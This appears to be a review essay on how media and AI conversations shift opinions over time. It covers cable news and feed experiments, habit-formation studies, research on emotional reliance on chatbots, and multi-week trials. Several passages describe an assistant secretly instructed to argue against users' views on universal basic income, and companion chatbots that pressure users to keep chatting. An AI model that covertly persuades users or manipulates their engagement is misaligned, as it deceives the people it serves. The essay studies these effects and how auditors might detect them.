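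In a Facebook experiment, Ro'ee Levy (2021) invited users to subscribe to news outlets, including ones they would normally disagree with. Each subscription counted as one dose but delivered many articles. According to *Social Media and Polarization Slides* (2024), 17,635 people answered the final survey. Stray and colleagues report that subscribing to outlets from the other side reduced polarization by about 1 point on a 100-point scale.

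| Study | Dose and duration | Outcome | Effect | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and Yurukoglu | 2.5 extra minutes of Fox News a week, for years | Republican vote share | +0.3 percentage points | Not measured |
| Broockman and Kalla | 5.8 hours of CNN a week for four weeks | Rating of Trump | −3 points | Almost nothing after two months |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 91% fewer hostile posts for seven days | Warmth towards the other party | +2.1 points | Not measured beyond the next day |
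| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm for seven weeks | Conservative views | +0.12 SD | New accounts followed; later opinions not measured |
| Stray and colleagues | Altered feeds for three to four months | Gap between ratings of the two parties | −1.5 points | Not measured |

### Campaign messages and second exposures

Of the studies in the table, only the CNN experiment measured opinions more than a day after exposure ended. Research on election campaigns has examined decay more closely. Baum and colleagues cite Hill and colleagues (2013) among several studies in which persuasion faded fairly quickly and left only a small lasting effect. If an advertisement's effect had a half-life of three days, daily advertisements would build up to nearly five times the effect of one, but ten days after the last of them, only a tenth of that total would remain. Advertisements shown in the month before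 the final week of a campaign would therefore have little effect on election day.

Very few experiments have assigned people to read partisan news more than once. Levendusky (2013) showed people like-minded political editorials or non-political articles on two occasions. Two exposures polarized attitudes more than one, but the second added less than the first. Lecheler and de Vreese (2013) found that repeated exposure could have no effect beyond that of a single exposure. Both results suggest saturation, which Baum and colleagues also predicted, though their own two-dose experiment was too small to settle the matter. With only two doses, researchers can't distinguish a logarithmic curve from a plateau, or tell whether the second dose had a weak effect or the first dose's effect had partly faded before the second.

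### Why long studies and short experiments disagree

Baum and colleagues note that experiments have generally found smaller effects of partisan media than observational studies have. Part of this difference may come from how researchers measure exposure. The extra viewing in the channel-number study comes to about 22 hours over ten years, and the CNN viewers watched about the same amount in a month. If the effect depends on total hours, the two studies don't conflict, because the CNN experiment should have changed voting by roughly 0.3 percentage points, and a sample of 763 people is far too small to detect that.

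If the effect is instead proportional to hours per week, it should have been about 42 percentage points in the CNN experiment, because the viewers' weekly dose was about 140 times as large as 2.5 minutes. Broockman and Kalla would certainly have noticed an effect that large. The effect must therefore grow much more slowly than the weekly dose, or the people in the two studies must differ greatly in how easily they change their votes. The second explanation is also plausible, because 92 percent of the CNN experiment's participants were Republicans (CJR, 2022), whereas a channel number presumably has its largest effect on casual viewers.

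Competing messages also keep experimental effects small. Participants in the CNN experiment could still watch Fox News and talk to friends who did, and those in the feed experiments could still see other content on their phones. In an observational study, most of the messages a person sees may support the same views, because the person chose the sources and friends they come from.

Self-selection inflates observational estimates when people's existing views determine what they watch, as in the imaginary town. But it can also be a real part of media influence, when a small change in someone's views leads them to choose more of the same material. Short experiments exclude both effects, which makes their estimates trustworthy but possibly too low. Gauthier and colleagues allowed seven weeks for this feedback to develop and let people follow whomever they liked, which may be why they found a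 lasting change in behaviour.

Decay probably matters most when exposure stops, and for many people it never stops. The three-month feed experiment suggests that duration alone doesn't make effects large. Together, the studies are more consistent with a modest effect that regular exposure maintains than with one that keeps growing at the rate of the first week.

### What applies to a chatbot

If regular use of an assistant maintains an effect in the same way, researchers could measure that effect by asking a random group of regular users to stop and comparing them with those who continue.

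The CNN experiment also suggests that researchers should study omissions. Single-session studies usually test an assistant that argues for something. An assistant that regularly left out one side's best facts might change what users know without making an argument, and users would have little to object to.

People may not choose an assistant for its politics, which would weaken political self-selection. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, argue that this happens with television, where a partisan channel's non-political features can attract viewers who don't fully share its slant. Similarly, someone who picks an assistant because it is good with spreadsheets could be exposed to a slant they weren't looking for.

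Cultivation research is harder to apply to chatbots. It assumes that television shows millions of people much the same patterns, which researchers can record and count. A chatbot's answers depend on what each user asks and how they phrase it. Two people who use a chatbot for the same number of hours may receive opposite messages, so hours of use would be an even cruder measure of dose than hours of television.

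Viewers of the same programme can discuss it, and opponents can see a broadcast and reply to it. Only the user sees an AI assistant's answer, so a misleading one may meet less resistance. It also can't reach other people the way television's stories reached Gerbner's light viewers, unless the user repeats it.

A feed continues to show posts from accounts its user followed months earlier. A chatbot that remembers past conversations could similarly let a user's earlier choices affect later ones, although an ordinary chatbot has no list of followed accounts. Users can ask a chatbot for the other side's case, which they can't do with a feed.

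## Habit formation and the growing use of AI

A conversation with an AI assistant can change what a person believes about the topic discussed, which is the effect most experiments on AI persuasion have tested. It can also make the person more likely to use the assistant again, until they turn to it by default whenever they have a question, a draft to write or a bad day. This habit exposes them to the assistant more often, even if no conversation ever changes their opinion.

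The effect of more frequent conversations depends on the dose-response curve. In the decay model with a 30-day half-life, going from weekly to daily conversations raises the steady-state effect more than sixfold, even though each conversation is no more persuasive than before. If the cumulative effect is capped at 3 points, the same change makes almost no difference. Heavier use could still matter under that cap if it replaced conversations with doctors, colleagues or friends who would have corrected the assistant's mistakes.

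### How long a habit takes to form

A habit links an action to a cue, which is a familiar situation such as finishing breakfast or opening a blank document. Each time a person responds to the cue with the same action, the link gets stronger, and eventually the cue triggers the action with little thought. A reward, such as a quick and useful answer, gives the person a reason to repeat the action. It is unclear whether every repetition needs a reward, though early theorists thought that no habit could form without one.

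Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2009), in *How are habits formed*, followed 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, for 84 days. Each volunteer chose a healthy behaviour and tied it to a daily event, for example eating a piece of fruit with lunch or running for 15 minutes before dinner. They went online each day to report whether they had done it and to rate how automatic it felt, on a scale from 0 to 42. The researchers then fitted this curve to each person's ratings:

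y = a − be^(−cx)

Here y is the rating on day x, a is the plateau, b is the distance from the starting rating to the plateau, and c sets how fast the rating approaches the plateau. This is the ceiling formula in continuous time. With the median values (a = 35, b = 30, c = 0.042), the rating starts at 5 and reaches about 13 after a week, 26 after a month and 33 after 66 days. It rises by nearly 8 points in the first week and about half a point in the tenth.

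Lally and colleagues calculated how long each person would take to reach 95 percent of their plateau. The median was 66 days, and the range was 18 to 254. These figures describe only the 39 people whose ratings fitted the curve well, out of 82 who provided enough data, though they are often quoted as the time it takes to form a habit. Many of the others had performed the behaviour less consistently, and a few people's ratings still seemed to be rising in a straight line when the study ended. The 254 days is a projection, since nobody was observed for more than 84 days. Missing a single day lowered ratings by only 0.29 points on average, and they recovered once the person resumed.

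In *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* (2023), Buyalskaya and colleagues used more than 12 million records of gym attendance and more than 40 million of hand-washing in hospitals, rather than self-reports. They treated a behaviour as habitual once its context predicted it about as well as it ever would. Going to the gym typically took months to become a habit, while hand-washing took weeks. Part of this difference may come from counting days rather than repetitions. A nurse can wash their hands dozens of times in a shift, but few people go to the gym more than once a day, so the hand-washing habit may have needed just as many repetitions.

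Singh and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of health habits in *Time to Form a Habit*, published in 2024. Only four reported how long a habit took to form. The medians were 59 to 66 days, the averages were 106 to 154 days, and individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days. The averages are so far above the medians because some people took much longer than most.

If asking an assistant becomes automatic at a pace similar to that of the habits Lally and colleagues studied, a four-week study would end before the habit had plateaued for most people. On their median curve, a person is about 70 percent of the way to the plateau by day 28. The pace could easily differ for AI, since people consult an assistant in many situations and may form a habit in some of them, such as writing emails, long before others.

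### How economists test for habit

Economists say a habit has formed when using something today increases later use. Someone who simply likes a product will also keep using it, so persistent use alone doesn't show a habit. To detect one, researchers have to change today's use at random, remove whatever changed it, and check whether later use is still different.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, applied this test to social media. They recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones that recorded screen time. For three weeks, they paid a randomly chosen group of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. While the payments lasted, this group used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than the control group, a reduction of 39 percent. In the three weeks after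 the payments ended, the group still used them for 19 fewer minutes a day, and in the next three weeks, 12 fewer.

The 56-minute difference includes the direct effect of the payments, so the drop from 56 to 19 doesn't measure how fast the habit faded. Only the 19- and 12-minute differences exclude that effect. If the difference kept shrinking at the rate it fell from 19 to 12, it would halve about every four and a half weeks.

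The participants' predictions of how much they would use the apps after the payments ended were close to their actual use. But the researchers' model predicted that people who took the habit fully into account would start cutting down as soon as they heard about the payments, three weeks before the payments began. The participants' actual reduction was only 12 percent of the predicted amount, and may have been zero. People can apparently know that using an app today will make them use it more tomorrow, and still ignore this when deciding how much to use it.

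Allcott and colleagues also gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. It reduced use by 22 minutes a day, which suggests that people had been using the apps more than they would have chosen in advance. The researchers then estimated that without such self-control problems, use would eventually fall by 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent. Less use today would weaken the habit, which would reduce use tomorrow, and so on. In this case, habit more than doubles the short-run effect. They did not observe the 48-minute reduction, and the estimate depends on assumptions, such as that the habit fades at a constant rate, as in the decay equation.

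The test can't show why earlier use affects later use. A participant who used Instagram less might have lost the reflex of opening it, found a new hobby or fallen behind on their friends' news. In a 2026 policy brief with the same main title, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song point out that a habit needn't leave people worse off, because it can reflect learning that benefits them. Someone who has learned how to get good answers from an assistant has a sound reason to use it more.

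To run the same test on AI, researchers could pay a random group of regular users to stop using their assistant for a few weeks, then measure how much they use it after the payments end. The AI studies of 2025 and 2026 instead asked people who they would like to talk to next.

### One conversation about an emotional experience

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) write in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that few people open a general-purpose assistant looking for comfort. Someone might ask for help with a tense email, complain about the colleague it is going to, and get a sympathetic reply. In an American survey they cite, about 25 percent of users had turned to AI for emotional support, although only about 3 percent of conversations on platforms such as ChatGPT and Claude involve it. Shi and colleagues argue that a good experience of this kind makes people more likely to choose AI next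 time and less likely to choose a person. They call this *path dependence*, meaning that earlier choices influence later ones.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes two experiments in which participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, regardless of their preference. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and it received the same instructions to listen with empathy as the human listeners. Afterwards, participants chose whether to discuss their next emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger.

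Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1 percent chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. This gap alone does not show that five minutes with a chatbot changed the minds of a quarter of the participants, because it does not account for how many people in each group had wanted an AI before the chat. Those numbers can be worked out from the group sizes that Shi and colleagues report.

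| Assigned partner | Wanted AI before the chat | Chose AI for next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Another participant (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Most of the shift in choices was towards people, among participants who had just talked to one. They had expected a stranger to be judgmental, and after the chat they rated their partner 1.2 points less judgmental on a seven-point scale. Talking to the AI also improved participants' opinion of it, by 1.1 points for emotional support, but hardly raised the share who chose it. The comparison with the earlier choice is a little rough because the wording changed from "another participant" to a human stranger, and the experiment had no control group without a conversation. Still, the experiment seems to show path dependence in both directions, and it gives no reason to think that the pull towards AI is stronger.

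All of this happened within one session, and participants stated their preference minutes after the chat. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be short-lived, which is one reason they also analysed a four-week trial.

### A month of daily conversations with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results of that trial, which researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran. The 981 participants talked to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a type of topic (personal, non-personal or anything they liked) with a way of talking (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence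 on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the assigned topic or way of talking on these outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot for longer had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

The researchers randomised only the assigned conditions, so the link between longer use and loneliness is a correlation. Long conversations may have made people lonelier, but people who were becoming lonelier may also have talked for longer. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to randomise how many minutes people talk.

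The lack of a significant effect also applies only to differences between kinds of conversation. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT daily, and there was no group that didn't use it, so if daily use had made all nine groups equally lonelier, comparing them would not have shown it.

Shi and colleagues studied a different outcome in the same 981 people. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick a chatbot, a human or both, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

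| Assigned topic | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

People who discussed non-personal topics also used the chatbot every day for four weeks, but their preferences hardly changed, so daily use alone was not enough to make people want to confide in an AI. Compared with this non-personal group, the share choosing AI rose by about 13 percentage points more in the personal group and 11 points more in the open-ended group, and both differences were statistically significant. Only the personal group had a significantly larger fall in the share choosing a human.

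The open-ended group is closest to ordinary use. Only 9.6 percent of its conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43.1 percent in the personal group, yet its shift towards AI was nearly as large. Perhaps a few such conversations produce most of the effect and further ones add little. The estimates for the two groups overlap too much to be sure, and participants weren't assigned a number of emotional conversations, so these figures don't establish a dose-response curve.

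The column for day 1 has a more serious problem. Random assignment should have made the three groups similar, but 31.6 percent of the personal group already chose AI, compared with 20.2 percent of the non-personal group. If the groups were about the same size, differences this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 1,000. Uneven dropout is a possible cause, because the researchers enrolled 2,539 people and excluded those who missed too many daily tasks or hardly used the chatbot. People who dislike confiding in a machine may have been more likely to drop out when told to confide in one every day. Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's initial preference, but the people who stayed could also have differed in how easily their preferences changed.

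Shi and colleagues conclude from the trial that path dependence is "a feature of ordinary exposure". The results support a weaker claim, that a month of personal conversations probably makes people more willing to confide in a chatbot. The last survey measured preferences on day 28, at the end of a month in which participants were instructed to talk to ChatGPT every day. It didn't measure whom they turned to in the following weeks, so it didn't test habit in the economists' sense.

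### Why a single session cannot detect a habit

A one-session study can't show whether people form a habit of talking to an AI, because the researchers decide when the conversation takes place and the participant has no opportunity to come back. Asking people whether they intend to come back is a poor substitute, because a habit is partly what people do without intending to. The early change is also small. On the median curve from Lally and colleagues, the first repetition raises the automaticity rating by 1.2 points out of 42.

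Adding sessions to a study doesn't capture habit formation if the researchers schedule all of them. A trial with one compulsory conversation a day can measure how opinions respond to a fixed number of conversations, but it leaves out any increase in use that those conversations would have caused. An experiment with fixed viewing times would likewise miss the feedback in Martin and Yurukoglu's model of Fox News viewers.

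### Why heavier use is not itself evidence of manipulation

A person may use an assistant more each month because it has improved, because they have found new tasks for it, because opening it has become automatic, or because it has pressed them to stay. Hours of use don't distinguish these causes, so evidence of manipulation has to come from what the assistant does. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users of AI companions, which are chatbots designed for friendship or romance, said their companions often expressed needs of their own and made them feel responsible for the companions' wellbeing. One participant suspected that the platform was partly trying to nudge them into chatting. These self-reports can't show how much the pressure increased anyone's use.

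It is harder to tell whether warmth is manipulative than whether pressure is. In the four-week trial, people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end, and each standard deviation of validation was associated with about twice the odds. But validation was not randomised, and people who share more problems receive more sympathy. Sharing problems predicted the choice of AI almost as strongly. Researchers could separate the effects of validation and sharing problems by randomly giving some users a less validating version of the same assistant and recording how often they return. If those users returned less often than the others, validation would be a cause of heavier use. Whether it was also manipulative would depend on whether users still wanted it once they knew about it.

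## Multi-week trials of AI influence on opinions

The month-long ChatGPT trial measured people's loneliness and whom they wanted to confide in, and nobody had instructed the chatbot to argue for anything. Only a few studies have measured opinions over several weeks of conversations with an AI. The largest and best controlled is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla. The researchers gave 3,160 American voters an AI assistant for everyday use, and for eight weeks it argued with some of them about one policy without telling them.

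### An assistant that argued in passing

Velez and colleagues built their own assistant, with web search, voice input and most of the other features of a commercial chatbot. They emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to complete tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, so that they would be used to the assistant before it began arguing about the policy. Average trust in the assistant rose slightly in that time, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

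In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided the active users into three groups. The 1,106 people in the control group kept the ordinary assistant. The 1,422 people in the stealth group got an assistant with an extra instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. The assistant was supposed to do this briefly, and only when the conversation already touched on a related subject. The remaining 632 people used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had a single overt conversation, in which a chatbot inside the final survey challenged their view of UBI.

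Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans seem to have firm views on it, and because it relates to jobs, money and automation, which people already discuss with assistants. During the eight weeks, they paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, but they didn't know its topic.

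At the end, 81 percent of each group answered three questions about UBI. The stealth group's opinions were 0.034 SD (margin of error about 0 to 0.069) closer to the side the assistant had argued than those of people with the ordinary assistant, or about 0.05 points on the five-point answer scale. The single overt conversation moved opinion by 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41), or about 0.49 points. If the question about a UBI of $1,500 a month had been a referendum, the stealth assistant would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) and the overt conversation by 21.

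The stealth effect is only just distinguishable from zero. It was statistically significant in the test that Velez and colleagues preregistered, which counted only movement towards the argued side, but it would have been borderline in a test that allowed for movement in either direction.

The tenfold gap also somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two effects, because participants answered right after the overt conversation, when some of the stealth arguments were already weeks old. If the effect of the overt conversation about UBI faded as fast as the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues followed up in 2025, 0.13 to 0.15 SD would remain after a month, still about four times the stealth effect. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later to measure how long each effect lasted, but they dropped it because the stealth effect was so small.

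### How much of the argument reached people

The stealth group held 92,308 conversations, or about 65 per person. The assistant raised UBI in about 3.4 percent of them, and 40 percent of the group never encountered it.

| Average per person in the stealth group | Number |
|---|---|
| Conversations | 65 |
| Conversations with a possible opening for UBI | 18 |
| Conversations in which the assistant mentioned UBI | 2.2 |
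| Conversations in which it argued its assigned side | 1.2 |

A classifier identified the openings, which were messages that could lead the assistant to raise UBI. The assistant took only about one in nine, so its restraint, as well as the rarity of suitable conversations, kept exposure low. The instruction discouraged it from forcing the subject, and a second AI model deleted closing paragraphs where the mention of UBI seemed forced. When assigned to argue against UBI, the assistant often described the policy's benefits before expressing any doubts, which helps explain why only about half of the mentions counted as arguing the assigned side.

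The mentions were also short. The sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. People in the stealth group saw 2.2 mentions each, so they read very roughly 120 words about UBI in eight weeks, a little over half the amount in the single overt chat.

Velez and colleagues expected almost everyone in the stealth group to encounter UBI. After five weeks only a third had, so the researchers added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on its home page. All three groups got these features, so the comparison remained fair. The share who had encountered UBI rose to 60 percent by the end. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

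### Rare exposure and weak exposure

The 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes people who never received an argument. Among those who answered the final survey, being in the stealth group raised by 51 percentage points the chance of having at least one conversation that argued the assigned side. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives the complier effect, the estimated effect on people who received an argument because they were in the stealth group. Velez and colleagues put it at 0.068 SD, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 0.136. The division is valid only if the instruction changed opinions solely through those conversations, and not, for example, through mentions that were too balanced to count as arguments.

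Based on the complier effect, people the assistant never reached account for a factor of two in the tenfold gap. If everyone who received an argument had moved by 0.36 SD, the stealth group's average would have been about 0.18 SD, because half the group received none. The remaining factor of five must come from weaker or older arguments.

One analysis by Velez and colleagues suggests that the effect depends on how recent the conversation was. Among the 24 percent of respondents who'd had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the day before they finished the survey, the complier effect was 0.14 SD, about twice the overall figure. It fell to 0.087 SD when the researchers widened the window to a week. A brief argument may therefore lose much of its effect within days. But the researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and people who talked to the assistant about money the day before a survey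 may differ from those who didn't.

The arguments' shorter length could explain the rest of the difference. If an argument's effect were proportional to its word count, a 54-word argument would have about a quarter of the overt chat's effect, or 0.09 SD. The estimate of 0.14, with a margin of roughly 0.1 either way, is consistent with that. By this rough estimate, the stealth effect was about a tenth of the overt one because half the people received no argument, the rest received short ones, and the effects of those had partly faded by the time of the survey.

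### A pilot on social media and mental health

A pilot with the same assistant produced a larger effect. In July 2026, before the UBI experiment began, Velez and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of two versions of the assistant. If social media came up, one version argued that it was good for mental health, while the other gave a balanced account. The researchers then paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant rather than waiting for the subject to come up.

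The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.168 SD (interval 0.095 to 0.240). Three weeks later the effect was 0.101 SD. The researchers removed both instructions but kept asking the same questions for another six weeks.

| Weeks after the first survey | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect (SD) | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Predicted with a four-week half-life | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

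Each measurement has a margin of error of about ±0.08. Steady fading with a half-life of four weeks fits them well, but so does an early drop followed by a plateau near 0.06. Only the last measurement is evidence that the effect was disappearing altogether, and it is too imprecise to show which pattern is right. The most persistent change was in a factual belief. Eight weeks after the first survey, participants who'd had the one-sided version were still about 0.1 SD less inclined to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

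Velez and colleagues ran the pilot mainly to check that their platform could deliver different instructions, and they didn't preregister it. But it does show that an assistant can change opinions on some subjects without admitting that it has a position. The weak result for UBI therefore doesn't mean that covert arguments can't persuade people.

### Whether the influence accumulated

In the UBI experiment, a dose for testing accumulation is one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. Participants received 1.2 doses on average, but many received none, and the rest averaged about 2.7, or roughly one every three weeks.

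Participants answered one question about UBI every week. In the seven weekly surveys, the stealth effect ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD and never differed significantly from zero, which Velez and colleagues describe as "no clear evidence of increasing effects over time". These results rule out fast growth, such as a rise to 0.1 SD by the seventh week, but not slow growth. Each weekly estimate has a margin of about 0.04 SD either way, so the results would also have looked flat if the effect had climbed evenly from zero to the final 0.034 SD. For the first five weeks, two-thirds of the stealth group had not yet encountered UBI, so most of the seven surveys came before there was much influence to accumulate.

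The researchers also checked whether people with more exposure changed their opinions more. Because people's own choice of topics affected how many arguments they received, the researchers predicted each person's exposure by replaying their conversations from the first four weeks through the stealth assistant and counting how often it would have raised UBI. The third of participants with the highest predicted exposure went on to receive 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, 2.4 times the 0.78 received by the third with the lowest, but their opinions moved no further. For each standard deviation increase in predicted exposure, the effect changed by −0.003 SD, with an uncertainty range from −0.045 to 0.038.

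This test was too weak to detect an effect that grew by the same amount with each conversation. If 1.2 conversations produced a shift of 0.034 SD, each one added about 0.028 SD. The top third received 1.09 more conversations than the bottom third, so their opinions should have shifted about 0.03 SD further. The two groups would be about 2.2 standard deviations apart if predicted exposure followed a bell curve, so the expected rise is 0.014 SD per standard deviation of predicted exposure, well within the margin of error. Exposure also varied with people's interests. Someone who often asks about money and jobs may have already thought about UBI and be harder to persuade, which would hide a real effect of the extra conversations.

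A few other results are weak evidence that the number of doses mattered. The assistant raised UBI more often when it argued in favour (3.0 conversations per person) than when it argued against (1.8). The stealth effect was 0.057 SD for opponents of UBI, who received the arguments in favour, and 0.022 SD for supporters, who received the arguments against. Opponents don't seem to have been easier to persuade in general, since in the overt conversation they moved 0.22 SD and supporters moved 0.42 SD. But the arguments in favour were also more direct, and the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data. They also found larger effects among people who had used the assistant most in the first four weeks, although most of the subgroup differences could be due to chance.

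Even if the decay model is exactly right, doses three weeks apart might barely build on one another. With a half-life of one week, only an eighth of a dose's effect is left when the next arrives, and repetition can raise the total effect to at most about 14 percent above that of a single dose. With the four-week half-life that fits the pilot, about 60 percent is left, and three doses would have nearly twice the effect of one. The experiment's estimates are too imprecise to distinguish these cases.

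Its results are even less informative about frequent conversations on a subject, since no group had more than one overt conversation. Suppose someone had a discussion like the one in the pilot every week, and each discussion's effect of 0.168 SD halved every four weeks. If the effects added up, the total would level off at about six times that, or 1 SD. If the total had a low ceiling, or if each conversation only refreshed the effect of the one before, it would stay close to 0.168 SD. So the experiment is good evidence about one realistic case, in which a restrained assistant mentions a policy a few times in two months, but not about frequent mentions.

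### What users noticed

Although the arguments were rare and short, the stealth group agreed more than the control group that the assistant seemed to be trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or to keep using it, by 0.11 SD in each case. The overt chat produced a much larger difference, with people rating it 1.55 SD higher than a placebo chat for trying to persuade them. It still changed far more minds than the stealth arguments did, so recognising an attempt to persuade didn't prevent it from working.

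Reduced willingness to continue could be an early sign of wear-out, though the stealth group sent about as many messages as the others and reported about the same level of trust. But the researchers paid people to hold ten conversations a week, which would have kept annoyed users from leaving.

Velez and colleagues conclude from these reactions that a company seeking a larger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, which would make the effort easier to notice and drive users away. They also conclude that outside auditors could look for covert persuasion, since it has to appear in the assistant's replies, by asking the same questions regularly and checking whether the answers had become more political. This would be harder if an assistant's slant depended on each user's existing views, as it did in this experiment, because auditors would have to pose as users with different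 opinions.

### Four weekly conversations in Italy

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had people discuss the same subject with an AI repeatedly, which the UBI experiment did not do. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults held four weekly conversations, each with ten messages from the participant and ten from the model. Each participant's subject was climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After every session, participants rated how strongly they held their initial position and how much the conversation had changed their views. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity.

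Most people's conviction changed little over the four weeks. Those who began highly convinced mostly stayed that way, and those who did move usually went to a neighbouring part of the scale. Yet many reported after a session that the conversation had changed their opinion at least moderately. Carrillo and colleagues interpret these reports as a feeling of having been influenced rather than as a measure of lasting change. The reports are therefore unsuitable for measuring accumulation. Someone who answers 50 out of 100 after each of four sessions has reported a total change of 200 points but may still hold the view they started with.

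The trial can't show what the conversations caused, because it had no control group. Carrillo and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four models, but everyone had all four conversations. Stable convictions could mean that the models had no influence, or that their influence offset a drift in the other direction. The trial also didn't test persuasion as the other experiments did, because the models weren't pushing everyone towards a fixed position, and in the early rounds the website offered participants ready-made replies that questioned the model's claims. Only 814 of the 2,545 people invited completed all four sessions, and those who did may have been unusually patient with chatbots.

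The title's claim that AI persuades only susceptible people goes beyond this evidence. People who trusted AI more, and who were more agreeable or extraverted, reported more opinion change. But people who trust AI may also be quicker to credit it with changing their minds. To show that trust makes people easier to persuade, the researchers would have needed to compare trusting people who had the conversations with equally trusting people who didn't.

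*Talk2AI* (2026), which documents the trial's data, criticises earlier research for measuring opinion change only once, at the end. The four rounds of answers let other researchers follow individuals from week to week. They also record conviction separately from the feeling of being influenced, which a single question would have mixed together.

### Lemonade recommendations over 15 days

*Persuasion at First Sight?* (Ischen, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) reports a Dutch trial of commercial messages, in which 242 people were invited to get a recipe from a text-based virtual assistant every weekday for three weeks. In only three of the 15 planned conversations, on days 5, 10 and 15, the assistant also recommended a drink to go with the meal, each time a lemonade or ginger beer from the same little-known brand. After each recommendation, participants rated the brand and the assistant on seven-point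 scales.

| After recommendation | 1 (day 5) | 2 (day 10) | 3 (day 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the brand | 4.55 | 4.76 | 4.91 |
| Intention to buy it | 4.04 | 4.07 | 4.30 |
| Trust in the assistant | 4.76 | 4.74 | 4.81 |

Attitudes toward the brand improved by 0.36 points, or about a third of a standard deviation, between the first and third recommendations. The third recommendation added slightly less than the second, but the difference is far too small to establish how the effect changes with repetition.

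Ischen and colleagues conclude that persuasion doesn't happen at first sight, because "some interaction is needed". Their design couldn't test this. Participants didn't rate the brand before the first recommendation, so that recommendation may have had a larger effect than the other two combined. There was also no control group, and each questionnaire showed participants the brand's name again, which could have made them like it more through mere exposure. Participants also rated two drinks brands that the assistant never mentioned. If those ratings hadn't changed, that would have been some evidence against this explanation, but the study analysed only the recommended brand.

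The researchers looked for feedback between use, trust and persuasion. People who trusted the assistant more than usual on day 10 liked the brand more than usual on day 15, but the same pattern didn't appear between days 5 and 10, or for the intention to buy. The number of conversations didn't predict trust, but it hardly could have, because almost everyone talked to the assistant nearly every day, partly to earn a bonus.

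### Whether exposure is the bottleneck

Velez and colleagues argue that one-session studies probably overstate the political risk from chatbots, because these studies guarantee a persuasive conversation that rarely happens in ordinary use. Simon (2026), an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, made a similar case two months earlier in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks getting someone's attention is much harder.

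Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" and looks for effects outside them. During the 2026 American midterm elections, a few campaigns used chatbots to text voters. One campaign reported that 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is about two or three of every thousand voters targeted.

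Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising in those elections, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and no one knows how the vote would have gone without the advertisements.

A campaign's chatbot has to win the attention of strangers, whereas a personal assistant already has its user's attention. An assistant's political influence is limited mainly by how often politics comes up. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with its assistant, Claude, in late September 2026. About 0.5 percent were about elections or voting, and 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At those rates, someone who talks to an assistant about eight times a week, as the stealth group did, would have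 about two conversations a year about elections and 24 on the broader set of subjects. Individuals differ widely from these averages, and those who raise politics most often probably have the firmest views.

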